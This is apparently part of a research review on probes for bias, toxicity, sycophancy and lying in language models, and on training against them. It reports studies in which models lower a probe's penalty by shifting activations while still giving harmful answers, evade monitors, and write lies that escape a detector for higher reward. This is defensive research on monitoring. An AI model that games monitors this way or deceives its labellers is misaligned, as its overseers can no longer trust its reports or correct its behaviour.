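A developer can also remove information about race or gender by training a model against a classifier that tries to detect it. Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, tested this method on tweets. Their network had an encoder, which turned each tweet into a vector, and a classifier that used the vector for a simple task. The task was to predict either whether the tweet's sentiment was positive or whether the tweet mentioned another user. A second classifier, the adversary, tried to predict the author's race, gender or age from the same vector. The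 encoder's training minimised

task loss − adversary's loss

so it improved when the task classifier did well and the adversary did badly. The adversary kept training as well, to reduce its own loss. Its accuracy is a bias proxy much like a probe's score, and it fell to about 50%, the level of guessing, in every setting.

Elazar and Goldberg then froze the encoder and trained a new classifier on its vectors. The new classifier had the same design as the adversary and used the same data. In the test with sentiment and race, its accuracy was 56.0%, compared with 49.0% for the adversary. The table compares new classifiers on encoders trained with and without an adversary. The last column shows how much of the classifiers' advantage over guessing remained when the encoder was trained with an adversary.

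| Task and attribute | Without adversary | With adversary | Advantage remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, race | 64.5% | 56.0% | 41% |
| Mentions, race | 71.5% | 63.1% | 61% |
| Mentions, gender | 60.1% | 58.5% | 84% |
| Mentions, age | 59.4% | 57.3% | 78% |

The method removed some information, but far less than the adversary's accuracy suggested. For gender, the new classifier kept 84% of its advantage even though the adversary's accuracy was close to chance.

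A likely reason is that the encoder is trained only against the adversary's current weights. It can represent race in a way those weights don't detect, then change the representation again once the adversary learns to detect it. A new classifier can learn to detect race more easily because the vectors no longer change during its training.

Surprised by the gap, Elazar and Goldberg checked whether the encoder had learned to remove information about the author only from the tweets it was trained on. New classifiers reached 58.1% to 64.3% accuracy even on those tweets, which ruled this explanation out. New classifiers also consistently identified the race label of tweets that contained rarer words. Training adjusts the vectors of rare words less often, so those vectors may keep more information about the author.

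Stronger adversaries helped only somewhat. Using five at once reduced the new classifier's accuracy at predicting race from 56.0% to 54.8%, but with ten the network could not learn its main task. The researchers also tried data in which one racial group had written most of the positive tweets and the other most of the negative ones. On this data, the new classifier's accuracy was 60.6% with one standard adversary and 58.6% with five. A single larger adversary did worse, with accuracies of up to 69.4%.

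Information about race in the vector doesn't prove that the model's decisions depend on race, and these accuracies don't show whether the sentiment predictions did. Developers still want to remove that information because decisions can't depend on an attribute that no classifier can recover. The race labels were inferred from each tweet's words and its author's location, so the experiment was largely about dialect.

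Elazar and Goldberg point out that Li and colleagues (2018), who used a similar method to protect authors' privacy, reported only how well the adversary did. Readers could not tell from that figure whether the information was gone. Later researchers have used retrained probes, which are new probes fitted after training, to run the same check on fine-tuned language models.

### Stated and dialect-triggered stereotypes

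Dialect can also reveal a bias that a direct question misses. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) studied how language models treat speakers of African American English (AAE). They adapted the matched-guise technique from sociolinguistics, in which people hear recordings in two dialects or languages and judge the speakers.

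The models instead received tweets in AAE or in Standardized American English (SAE), inside prompts such as "a person who says … tends to be". No prompt mentioned race. In one version of the test, 2,019 AAE tweets each had an SAE translation, so only the dialect differed. The other version used unrelated tweets in the two dialects, which is more realistic because people who speak different dialects often write about different things. Both versions gave similar results.

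For each adjective, the researchers compared the probability that the model gave it after the two tweets in a pair:

association = average of log(probability after AAE / probability after SAE)

If a model gives "lazy" a probability of 0.002 after an AAE tweet and 0.001 after its translation, that pair contributes log 2, or about 0.69, to the average. A positive average means the model associates the adjective more with AAE. This is an invariance test, in which changing the dialect should not change the result.

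For comparison, the researchers repeated the procedure with the words "Black" and "White" in place of the tweets. A preprint of the study, *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024), lists the five adjectives that each model associated most strongly with African Americans in each test.

| Model | When the prompt names the group | When the prompt contains only the dialect |
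|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | dirty, suspicious, radical, persistent, aggressive | dirty, stupid, rude, ignorant, lazy |
| GPT-3.5 | brilliant, passionate, musical, imaginative, artistic | lazy, aggressive, dirty, rude, suspicious |
| GPT-4 | passionate, intelligent, ambitious, artistic, brilliant | suspicious, aggressive, loud, rude, ignorant |

The adjectives triggered by dialect were most similar to those Americans chose to describe African Americans in a 1933 survey, while the stated adjectives were closest to those from a 2012 survey. Texts in other dialects, such as Appalachian English, and texts with random errors did not produce the same effect, so the models weren't simply reacting to non-standard writing.

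The dialect also changed the models' decisions. When asked to match speakers to occupations, the models associated AAE least with jobs such as psychologist, professor and economist, and most with jobs such as cook, soldier and guard. In hypothetical trials where the only evidence was a tweet by the defendant, they convicted in 68.7% of cases when the tweet was in AAE and 62.1% when it was in SAE. When the prompt said the defendant had committed first-degree murder, they chose the death penalty over a life sentence in 27.7% of cases with AAE and 22.8% with SAE.

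To isolate the effect of dialect, Hofmann and colleagues had the models decide each case from one unrelated tweet, which no court would do. The percentages therefore show that dialect influences the models, but not how much it would influence them in a realistic case with other evidence.

### What human-feedback training changed

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the only models in the study trained with RLHF, had the widest gap between stated and dialect-triggered stereotypes. Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3.5 with GPT-3, its predecessor without RLHF. Favourability is the average rating of a model's top five adjectives, from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive). Stereotype strength is how much more the model associates African Americans, or African American English (AAE), with the adjectives from the 1933 survey than with other adjectives.

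| Measure | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 | Significant change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourability, group named | 0.22 | 1.05 | Yes |
| Favourability, dialect only | −1.15 | −1.03 | No |
| Stereotype strength, group named | 0.14 | −0.12 | Yes |
| Stereotype strength, dialect only | 0.15 | 0.19 | No |

The gap in favourability between the two tests grew from about 1.4 to 2.1 points, almost entirely because the stated stereotypes became more favourable. Hofmann and colleagues conclude that RLHF hides racism without removing it. They also write that models trained with RLHF show stronger covert prejudice, but they found no significant increase in their own comparison.

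The study does not show which measures the developers trained on. OpenAI might have rewarded GPT-3.5 for favourable statements about named groups, or the change might be a side effect of training it to be polite. The study also compares only one pair of models, whose training may have differed in other ways.

A developer who tested only prompts that name the group would have seen a large improvement while the dialect bias stayed about the same. Hofmann and colleagues attribute this to a lack of examples in common RLHF datasets that would teach a model to treat speakers of AAE and SAE equally. If they are right, the dialect bias remained because the training never covered it, not because the training shifted bias into dialect. BCT similarly had little effect on cues that differed greatly from those in its training data.

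Larger models processed AAE text better and showed less stated prejudice but stronger dialect prejudice. The newest model in the study was a 2023 version of GPT-4, so these results may not describe current models.

### Word associations in models that pass direct tests

Psychologists have long used indirect tests to detect prejudices that people won't admit to or don't know they have. The best known is the Implicit Association Test, which measures how quickly people sort words into paired categories. People are said to have an implicit bias if they sort faster when "male" is paired with "career" and "female" with "family" than when the pairs are swapped.

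Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, adapted this idea to language models, which have no comparable reaction times. Their preprint, *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (2024), describes the method. The prompt lists words such as "wedding" and "office" and tells the model to write one of two names, for example Julia or Ben, after each. The score is

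bias = share of Julia's words that are stereotypically female + share of Ben's words that are stereotypically male − 1

A score of 0 means no stereotype, and 1 means that the model assigned every word to the stereotyped name. In one test, GPT-4 assigned 14 school subjects to "girl" or "boy". Five of the seven subjects it assigned to "girl" were in the arts and humanities, and five of the seven it assigned to "boy" were sciences, so the score was 5/7 + 5/7 − 1 ≈ 0.43.

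GPT-4 did very well on direct tests. When a question about social groups did not contain enough information to answer, it correctly said so 98% of the time. But on the word test, Bai and colleagues found significant stereotypes on 19 of 21 topics across eight models trained with RLHF, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus.

They also tested whether the models made biased decisions. In one case, GPT-4 wrote short profiles of a Black and a White job candidate, then recommended one for an executive post and the other for a secretarial post. It tended to recommend the White candidate for the executive post. The models made biased decisions on 19 of the 21 topics as well, but the effects were smaller than in the word test.

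It is less clear what the word test measures. The model has to assign every word to one of two names, so it may sort the words by the most familiar pattern even if that pattern doesn't affect its advice. The strongest racial results came from the words "black" and "dark", which also have negative associations as colours. With African and Arab names, the bias was smaller but did not disappear. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that psychologists still disagree about what the original test measures in people. One view is that it reflects statistical patterns in a person's surroundings more than personal prejudice, and word vectors trained on ordinary text show similar associations.

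The decision test is therefore more relevant to a principal than the word test. Bai and colleagues designed the decisions to be relative and not obviously sensitive, so that models would answer them. This makes the test good at finding a bias, but it gives little evidence of how often the bias would affect ordinary use.

*Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models* reports similar associations in medical settings. Across 12,000 trials of the word test, the average score was 0.38, and the highest was for race, at 0.61. More capable models had higher scores: ChatGPT-4o scored 0.45 and the very small Qwen3-0.6B scored 0.22. Bai and colleagues had also found stronger associations in larger models, but they found no such trend in the models' decisions.

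### How training to avoid bias might strengthen it

The GPT-3.5 comparison suggested that RLHF leaves hidden stereotypes roughly unchanged. *Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) found that alignment training, which teaches a model to behave according to human values, can make implicit bias worse. When the context was ambiguous, the aligned models, unlike the unaligned ones, did not represent race in their early layers. Sun and colleagues suggest that a model that doesn't represent race also fails to activate the safeguards it learned against racial bias.

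The lists that contain "black" and "white" might be an example. A model that interprets these words as colours could put "agony" under "black" even if it would never generate anything similar about Black people.

If this explanation is right, a probe for race could mislead in a new way. In the experiments with word vectors and tweets, the information remained after its measure fell, but here the early layers may really contain less information about race, and the output is more biased for that reason. A developer who penalised a race probe during training might then remove information the model needs to recognise when to be careful.

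*Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* reports that letting a model reason before it answers can also reduce implicit bias, without training, but only in some cases.

### Hiring decisions and an edit that reduced bias

Instructions not to discriminate can also work in a simple test but fail in a realistic one. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) studied models that decide which job applicants to interview. Earlier studies had suggested that a short instruction was enough to eliminate differences between racial and gender groups.

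Karvonen and Marks then added details a real employer might include, such as the company's name, a description of its culture from its careers page, or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. With these details, interview rates differed by up to 12% between groups, even though the prompts still told the models not to discriminate. The gaps appeared in commercial models, including GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet, and in open ones, including Gemma-2 27B.

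They reduced the gaps by editing the model's activations while it ran. They first used a simple artificial dataset to find directions in the activations that correlate with race and gender. Then they applied affine concept editing, which replaces the component along each direction with a fixed value. In the two-number example, this would set the first number to the same value for every applicant. The method resembles that of Bolukbasi and colleagues but changes a language model's activations instead of a table of word vectors.

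The edit brought the difference in interview rates below 2.5% in every case and usually below 1%, with little loss in the model's other abilities. This is better evidence than a zero component along the gender direction, because the researchers measured decisions, which the edit doesn't equalise by construction, and did so in realistic settings quite unlike the artificial data they used to find the directions.

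The result holds even if some information about race or gender remains in the edited activations. A new classifier might still recover it, as Gonen and Goldberg did from edited word vectors. But any that remained had little effect on these decisions, which matters more to an applicant than whether a classifier can detect their race. Equal interview rates, like most measures of fairness, don't show whether the model chose the best applicants.

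Karvonen and Marks applied the edit after training, so the model's weights could not adapt to it. If a developer kept the edit in place and trained the model further on past hiring decisions that favoured men, the model could learn to use any information about gender that the edit had missed. A developer would therefore need to check that the gaps were still low after any further training.

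## Toxicity and sycophancy probes used in training

Training on a probe's score changes the model's weights, unlike the edit by Karvonen and Marks, and the model may learn to lower the score without changing what it writes. Whether training rewards this depends on how it uses the score. In experiments on toxic and harmful text, some models that lowered the score also wrote better responses, while others did not. The evidence on sycophancy is more limited because the two studies described below changed how a reward model scores responses but did not train a language model on the new scores.

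### A penalty on activations and a ranking of responses

A developer can add the probe's score to the loss that fine-tuning reduces:

total loss = language-modelling loss + λ · p(h)

Here h is the model's activation vector, p(h) is the probe's estimate of the probability that the text is toxic, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. Fine-tuning computes how a small change in each of the model's weights would change the loss. Because the loss includes p(h), this calculation passes through the probe into the activations, which makes the method a gradient penalty.

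Suppose h consists of two numbers, (1, 0.5). The probe doubles the first number, ignores the second, and converts the result x into a probability with 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which gives about 0.88. If training changes the first number to −1, the score drops to 0.12. If the later layers depend only on the second number, or adjust to the change in the first, the model writes the same text as before but receives a much smaller penalty.

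A developer can instead use the probe as a judge. The model writes several responses to a prompt, and the probe scores each one. The response with the lowest score becomes the preferred one, and the response with the highest score becomes the rejected one. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common way to train on such pairs, then reduces

DPO loss = −log σ(β · (r⁺ − r⁻))

where r⁺ is the logarithm of how much more probable the model now makes the preferred response than it did before training, r⁻ is the same for the rejected response, β controls how closely the model stays to the original, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). Before training, r⁺ and r⁻ are both 0, so the loss is 0.693. With β = 0.1, doubling the probability of the preferred response and halving that of the rejected one lowers the loss to 0.626. The first number in h could change from 1 to −1 with no effect on the loss, as long as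 both responses stayed equally probable.

So only the gradient penalty directly rewards the model for changing its activations while writing the same text. Ranking can fail in a different way when the probe gives a toxic response a low score, because that response can become the preferred one, and DPO will then train the model to write more like it.

### Toxicity probes in a small model

Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, tried both methods on Gemma-3-1B, a small open model from Google. They used the version without alignment training, because the instruction-tuned version rarely wrote anything toxic. They prompted the model to respond to toxic comments from Civil Comments, a collection of about two million public online comments.

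To fit each probe, they had the model respond to 500 comments and averaged its activations over each response at layer 20, where the probes worked best. An existing text classifier labelled each response as toxic or not, and they trained a logistic regression to predict that label from the averaged activations. Probes fitted to different sets of 500 responses had quite different weights. The average cosine similarity between ten of them was 0.25, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated.

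After training, the researchers compared three kinds of probe:

- **Training probes** supplied the scores used in training.
- **Held-out probes** came from the original model too, but had no influence on training. There were two of them.
- **Retrained probes** were two new probes that the researchers fitted to the trained model's activations.

In the ranking experiment, the model wrote five responses to each of 10,000 comments. The score from a single probe, the average of ten probes, or the text classifier determined the preferred and rejected responses for DPO.

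The penalty experiment simulated a developer who wants to train a model on unfiltered social media posts without making it more toxic. Wehner and Fritz fine-tuned the model on 10,000 toxic comments with λ = 1 and kept the probes' weights fixed. When they used ten probes, they applied them in rotation.

The table shows how many of the model's responses to 100 new comments were toxic, followed by the AUC of each kind of probe. The original model wrote 23 toxic responses in the ranking experiment and 22 in the penalty experiment.

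| Training | Toxic responses | Training probes | Held-out probes | Retrained probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, text classifier ranks | 11 | – | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| DPO, one probe ranks | 14 | 0.977 | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| DPO, ten probes rank | 15 | 0.987 | 0.994 | 0.992 |
| Fine-tuning, no penalty | 38 | 0.974 | 0.957 | 0.958 |
| Fine-tuning, one-probe penalty | 35 | 0.942 | 0.947 | 0.973 |
| Fine-tuning, ten-probe penalty | 35 | 0.958 | 0.943 | 0.957 |

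Ranking by probes reduced toxicity by about a third, and the probes still separated toxic from harmless responses afterwards. Fine-tuning on toxic comments increased toxicity, and the penalty prevented little of that increase.

These differences are small for a single training run per method, and Wehner and Fritz warn that the results are noisy. With 100 responses per model, chance can easily produce a difference of 10 points, so the drops from 23 to 14 and 15 could be due to chance, as could the smaller difference between 38 and 35. In separate runs, the researchers tried three ways of combining ten probes and four values of λ from 1 to 1,000. Toxicity ranged from 32% to 42%, compared with 40% without a penalty, and didn't fall steadily as λ rose. The study therefore doesn't establish that the penalty reduces toxicity.

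The comparison also favours the text classifier, because it both ranked the responses for training and counted the toxic ones in the test. A model could reach 11 partly by writing toxic text that this classifier misses. The probes learned from the same classifier's labels, but from only 500 examples each.

### Does preference training preserve what the probes detect?

In the first three rows, the probes were more accurate after training on the probe's rankings than after training on the text classifier's rankings, the opposite of what Goodhart's law would suggest. Wehner and Fritz propose that DPO with a probe leads the model to keep the features that the probe detects, because the model has to use them to tell preferred from rejected responses. With the text classifier, they argue, the model has no access to the representations behind the rankings.

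The loss function doesn't support this distinction, because DPO uses only the two texts and their probabilities. The model isn't given the probe's scores either. A weaker version of the idea could still be right, because pairs ranked by a probe differ strongly in whatever the probe detects at layer 20, and learning to favour one text might strengthen those features. To test this, a researcher could train one model on each set of rankings and compare the models' probes on the same fixed texts.

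Wehner and Fritz seem to have used different texts for each model. They computed AUC on "post-training activations", which they collect by having the model write a response that the classifier then labels, so the AUC in each row most likely describes that model's own new responses. A model trained on the classifier's rankings may write mostly borderline toxic responses, with classifier scores just above the cut-off, and those would be harder for any probe to separate from harmless ones.

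The paper doesn't report how many responses it used. If it used the 100 test responses, only 11 from the classifier-trained model were toxic. An AUC of 0.770 based on 11 toxic and 89 harmless responses has a 95% range of roughly 0.60 to 0.94. That range includes the 0.926 from the model trained with one probe, but not the 0.992 from the model trained with ten.

The retrained probes' score of 0.770 also probably understates how much information the activations still contained. The held-out probes, which are also linear, reached 0.866 on the same model, so a retrained probe with enough data should have done at least as well. The retrained probes may have had too few toxic examples. If each used 500 responses, as the original probes did, about 55 of those responses (11%) would have been toxic, compared with about 115 before training.

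Wehner and Fritz suggest that the model trained with the penalty partly evaded the probes used in training. With one probe, the training probe's AUC was 0.942, compared with 0.974 after fine-tuning without a penalty, while a retrained probe reached 0.973. This pattern is consistent with evasion, but the differences are small, about the size of those between the unpenalised model's own probes.

The experiment's design makes it easy to evade the probe in one particular way. The model was learning to reproduce existing comments, so the text was fixed and the penalty could fall only if the activations changed. Because all of the comments were toxic, the simplest way to reduce the penalty was to shift the activations so that the probe gave everything a lower score, toxic or not. Wehner and Fritz believe this is roughly what happened, with scores falling while their order stayed much the same.

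AUC cannot detect such a shift, because it depends only on the order of the scores. In the earlier example, the toxic texts score 0.9 and 0.6 and the harmless ones 0.7 and 0.2. Dividing every score by ten leaves the AUC at 0.75, but a monitor that flags scores above 0.5 now flags none of the texts instead of three. A developer can restore the monitor by refitting only the cut-off.

### A penalty that reached zero while harmful answers continued

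A larger experiment with a penalty on the model's own responses produced exactly this shift. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), by researchers in Zurich and Tübingen, used two models that comply with harmful requests. One was a version of Llama 3 8B without its usual tendency to refuse, and the other was Mistral 7B, which has no built-in moderation. The probe gives each token a score z(h), which is positive for harmful text, and training reduces

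probe loss = average over tokens of max(0, 1 + z(h))

plus a KL penalty that keeps the model's answers to harmless requests close to those of the original. The probe loss is zero once every token scores −1 or lower.

When the researchers kept the probe fixed, its loss went to zero, but the models continued to comply with harmful requests. Their StrongREJECT scores, which run from 0 to 1, stayed above 0.40. The activations for harmful and harmless answers were as far apart as before, but both groups had shifted so that they lay on the harmless side of the probe's boundary.

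The researchers then updated the probe after every training step by fitting it further to the model's current activations on a fixed set of labelled answers. This time, harmful compliance fell substantially. Shifting all the activations together no longer reduces the penalty, because the probe's boundary moves with them. The penalty still applies to what the model writes, so the remaining way to reduce it is to write answers more like those labelled harmless. Elazar and Goldberg's adversary also kept learning during training, but the text was fixed and the encoder could change only the vectors.

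Some of the new responses were poor. The probe loss specifies which side of a boundary a response should be on, but not what a good response looks like. The researchers selected checkpoints where average scores on three ability tests stayed within 5% of the original models' scores. At those checkpoints, the models explicitly refused at most 1% of harmful requests. They often reinterpreted the request instead, and one model responded to a question about making a bomb by giving a recipe for chicken fajitas. A large share of the responses, particularly Mistral's, were broken text.

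This study also shows that a retrained probe reveals little about behaviour. The researchers fitted new linear probes to each model and tested them all on the same labelled answers, 250 harmful and 250 harmless, so that differences between texts would not affect the comparison. The table shows the AUC for models trained with a single linear probe.

| Model | Original | Fixed probe (harmful compliance continued) | Updated probe (harmful compliance fell) |
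|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

A developer who looked only at retrained probes could not have told the failed training from the successful one.

### How to read a probe's AUC after training

The three kinds of probe are most useful in combination.

| Training probe | Held-out probe | Retrained probe | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | High | High | Training defeated one probe, but others still work |
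| Low | Low | High | The model represents the property differently, and only a new probe detects it |
| Low | Low | Low | Linear probes no longer detect the property, or there were too few examples to fit or test them |
| High | High | High | Texts with and without the property still produce different activations |

None of these patterns shows how often the model produces the behaviour. A probe can have an AUC of 0.99 on a model that writes one toxic response in a thousand and on a model that writes 500 in a thousand. If a model writes no toxic responses, the probe's AUC on that model's responses is undefined, because there are no positive examples. The developer needs a separate measure of behaviour, such as the share of toxic responses, that did not influence the training.

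Training against toxicity can succeed even if the AUC is high afterwards, because the aim is to change what the model writes. In the experiments with tweets, the aim was to remove information about the tweets' authors' race, so the training had failed if a new classifier could still detect it. A model that can't distinguish an insult from a compliment would be worse at avoiding insults, just as the models that did not represent race failed to identify cases that required care.

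Toxicity is also visible in the words themselves, so almost any model that processes language well will have different activations for toxic and harmless text. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, compared probes for harmful requests with a classifier that uses only the text. On one test set, whose safe prompts deliberately contain alarming words, the probes' AUC was 0.15 to 0.20 higher. On another, the advantage was as small as 0.03 for some models, and the probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful. Part of a probe's AUC can therefore come from alarming wording. Researchers who report a high AUC after training should also report a text classifier's AUC, to show how much the activations add.

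Tsatsos's results also provide a baseline for held-out probes. He fitted probes to four models before they were trained further, either to follow instructions or to imitate a reasoning model. This training didn't use the probes. The direction separating safe from unsafe prompts rotated by 17° to 35°, but the old probes' AUC on the first test set changed by at most 0.027. Held-out probes can therefore remain effective after a good deal of ordinary training, and a moderate rotation alone isn't evidence of obfuscation.

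A high AUC also does not show that the model uses the information when it answers. *Represented but misread* (2026) examined how post-training, the stage after a model's main training, affects the model's internal information about a text's authorship. Probe results at the text's tokens changed little. At the last position before the answer, probes detected authorship less well after post-training in four of six model families, on at least one set of texts. This position matters more to a principal, because a model can represent a fact about a text without using it in its advice.

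Wehner and Fritz say they can't tell whether the model in their ranking experiment stopped producing toxic reasoning internally or still represents toxic content while writing something harmless. For toxicity, the difference may matter little to the reader, but it matters more for lies, because the text can look the same whether or not the model is honest.

### A sycophancy score inside a reward model

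An earlier study applied a probe to sycophancy. Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, put it in the reward model, the separate model that scores responses during RLHF. They fitted it to about 400 labelled examples of sycophantic and non-sycophantic responses, and subtracted its score S from the ordinary reward R:

new reward = R − λ · S

Suppose λ is 0.5. A flattering response with R = 2.0 and S = 1.5 gets a new reward of 1.25, and a franker one with R = 1.6 and S = −0.5 gets 1.85. The new reward therefore ranks the franker response higher, reversing the order under the ordinary reward.

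The researchers tested the reward by best-of-N selection. OpenChat-3.5, an open language model, wrote up to 32 comments on each of 300 poems, and the reward model picked the one with the highest reward. The prompt stated that the user really liked the poem, that the user really disliked it, or nothing about the user's opinion. GPT-4 then judged which comments were more positive. The measure of sycophancy is the positivity gap:

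positivity gap = share of poems where "I like it" makes the comment more positive − share where "I dislike it" does

For example, comments by Starling-LM, another open model, were more positive than its neutral comments for 70% of the poems the user liked and 7% of those the user disliked, a gap of 63 points.

With the ordinary reward from UltraRM, a 13-billion-parameter reward model, the gap grew as the number of candidates increased, but with the new reward it shrank. In a smaller test with Starling-RM, a reward model half that size, the gap shrank with both rewards, but faster with the new one.

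No language model's weights changed in this experiment, although Wehner and Fritz describe the result as evidence about penalties during training. The penalty only affected which finished response the reward model picked, so the language model could not learn to produce sycophancy that the probe missed, and a retrained probe would have had no change to detect. Selection could still favour responses that the probe scored wrongly, but with at most 32 candidates that pressure was modest. The study shows that the probe detected something related to sycophancy, but not that the reward would remain reliable under reinforcement learning.

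The positivity gap also has the usual weakness of an invariance test, because comments that are equally bland about every poem have a gap near zero. Some of the probe's training examples may have encouraged such comments, because they labelled neutral comments on poems as non-sycophantic and comments that shared the user's view as sycophantic. Papadatos and Freedman didn't measure whether the selected comments were better criticism.

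The researchers tried to prevent the probe from penalising all agreement. When they first trained it only on questions of opinion, it scored any agreement as sycophantic, even agreement that the earth is round. They therefore added examples in which the user was right and labelled agreement with those users as non-sycophantic. But their main test involved rating poems, which have no correct rating, so it couldn't show whether the new reward preserved agreement with users who were right.

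### Removing the agreement direction

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested reward models on questions with known answers, where the user suggests an answer that may be right or wrong. They removed a probe's direction from the reward model's final activations instead of training on the probe's score. The direction is the difference between the average activation for responses that agree with the user's answer and the average for responses that give another answer. They subtracted each activation's component along this direction, as Bolukbasi and colleagues did with word vectors. The edit leaves the reward model's weights unchanged.

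The researchers tested the edit on five reward models, using four sets of multiple-choice questions. They measured how often a wrong suggestion makes a reward model incorrectly answer a question it would otherwise get right, and how often a right suggestion makes it correctly answer a question it would otherwise get wrong. The table shows both percentages before and after the edit, averaged over the four question sets.

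| Reward model | Misled by wrong suggestions | Helped by right suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 67.3 → 64.4 | 43.5 → 29.0 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 45.6 → 34.8 | 47.3 → 25.6 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 25.8 → 18.3 | 43.6 → 25.7 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 51.9 → 50.1 | 81.8 → 28.0 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 29.3 → 24.5 | 39.2 → 26.5 |

The edit reduced harmful agreement in 17 of the 20 combinations of model and question set, and helpful agreement in 18. On average, harmful agreement fell by about 6 percentage points and helpful agreement by about 24. BCT and the other consistency methods also reduced helpful agreement more than harmful agreement, though the gap was mostly smaller.

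After the edit, the share of wrong suggestions that misled AllenAI-Llama-8B on GSM8K-MC, a set of school maths problems, rose from 75.6% to 88.7%. The share of right suggestions that helped it fell from 96.3% to 27.6%. It would be odd for a model to defer more to users when they are wrong but far less when they are right. Fein and colleagues describe their measure in terms of how often the reward model prefers the correct answer. If the measure counts any wrong choice as being misled, even one the user didn't suggest, the edit may have damaged the model's judgement of the answers rather than made it more sycophantic.

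The edit worked much better for length. Before it, AllenAI-Llama-8B preferred a correct answer to an incorrect one 81.2% of the time when the correct answer was short, but only 56.2% of the time when it was long. Afterwards the figures were 81.9% and 75.5%. The older DeBERTa model had the opposite bias, with 49.5% for short correct answers and 83.7% for long ones. The edit changed these to 45.8% and 46.6%, which nearly closed the gap but left the model no better than guessing at either length.

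Fein and colleagues attribute the contrast to how the reward models represent each bias. A linear classifier on the activations separated long from short answers with an AUC between 0.84 and 1.00, and for most models removing one direction brought the AUC close to 0.5, which is chance. The AUC was only 0.49 to 0.77 for separating agreement with a wrong suggestion from agreement with a right one. The activations contain a direction for agreeing with the user, but it mostly doesn't distinguish justified from unjustified agreement, so subtracting it weakens both.

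## Lie detectors that help decide which answers are rewarded

A probe can also influence training indirectly, when it is used to choose which responses an expert reviews. In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) tested this with a probe for lies. They trained language models on the resulting preferences and counted how often the models lied afterwards. Some lied in 8% of their responses and others in 93%, depending mainly on three things a developer can control.

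### Who labels the responses

Training on human preferences depends on labellers, the people who choose the better of two responses. A labeller who doesn't know the facts may prefer a pleasant lie to an unwelcome truth, and training then rewards lying. Experts could check the facts, but they cost too much to review everything. Cundy and Gleave studied a compromise, which they call Scalable Oversight via Lie Detectors (SOLiD):

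1. Experts label a small set of responses as truthful or deceptive.
2. The developer fits a lie detector to the model's activations on those responses.
3. The detector scores all the other responses. Those it flags go to an expert, and the rest go to a cheap labeller.
4. The model trains on the labellers' choices.

The detector has no other role in training, whereas a probe penalty is part of the loss itself.

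To test this, Cundy and Gleave built DolusChat, a set of 65,000 simulated conversations written by commercial language models. In each one, the assistant has background information that includes something it might have reason to hide. A user asks a related question, and the dataset includes one truthful and one deceptive response. In one example, an app has recommended unsuitable content to children, and the chief financial officer asks whether anything unusual has happened. The truthful response reports the incident, and the deceptive one denies it.

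The assistant knows something the user doesn't, as in the economists' model of an adviser. But anyone who reads the background information can tell which response is true, so the experiment doesn't cover advice that nobody can check.

Cundy and Gleave used 5% of the conversations for the detector, 5% for the final test and the remaining 58,500 for training. The detector is a logistic regression on the model's middle-layer activations at the end of the response. Its AUC was 0.993 on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the study's main model. The detection rate, or true positive rate, is the share of lies the detector flags. Lowering the threshold raises this rate but also makes the detector flag more truthful responses. To catch more than 99% of lies, it had to flag over 10% of truthful responses.

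No people labelled the training data. A formula imitated them, using a reward of

- +2 for a lie that the detector misses
- +1 for a truthful response
- −1 for a lie that the detector flags.

This represents a cheap labeller who likes lies and an expert who always recognises them. In practice, experts make mistakes, and cheap labellers can often tell a good honest response from a poor one. DolusChat has no measure of how good an honest response is.

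### When lying pays

If the detector catches a share t of all lies, the average reward for a lie is

t × (−1) + (1 − t) × 2 = 2 − 3t

A truthful answer always gets a reward of 1, which is more than lying gets on average once t, the share of lies the detector catches, is above one third. If the detector catches 80% of lies, the average reward for lying is −0.4.

The training data contains choices between responses, not the rewards themselves. The probability that the labeller chooses the lie is

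exp(reward for the lie) / (exp(reward for the lie) + exp(reward for the truth))

This gives e²/(e² + e) ≈ 73% for a lie the detector misses and e⁻¹/(e⁻¹ + e) ≈ 12% for one it flags. Cundy and Gleave give 73% and 5%. The 5% seems to be a slip, because the formula gives that figure for a gap of 3 points, and the gap between the truth and a flagged lie is only 2. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026), which Cundy and Gleave co-wrote, uses the same rewards and gives 12%.

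The table applies these formulas to several detection rates.

| Detection rate | Average reward for a lie | Pairs in which the labeller chooses the lie | Escaped lies in 58,500 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.0 | 73% | 58,500 |
| 33% | 1.0 | 53% | 39,000 |
| 70% | −0.1 | 30% | 17,550 |
| 90% | −0.7 | 18% | 5,850 |
| 99% | −0.97 | 13% | 585 |

SOLiD gives its highest reward to lies that go undetected. At a detection rate of 70%, lying is a bad strategy on average, assuming the model's lies are as easy to detect as those in the dataset. If the model learns to write lies that escape detection 90% of the time, the average reward for a lie rises to 1.7.

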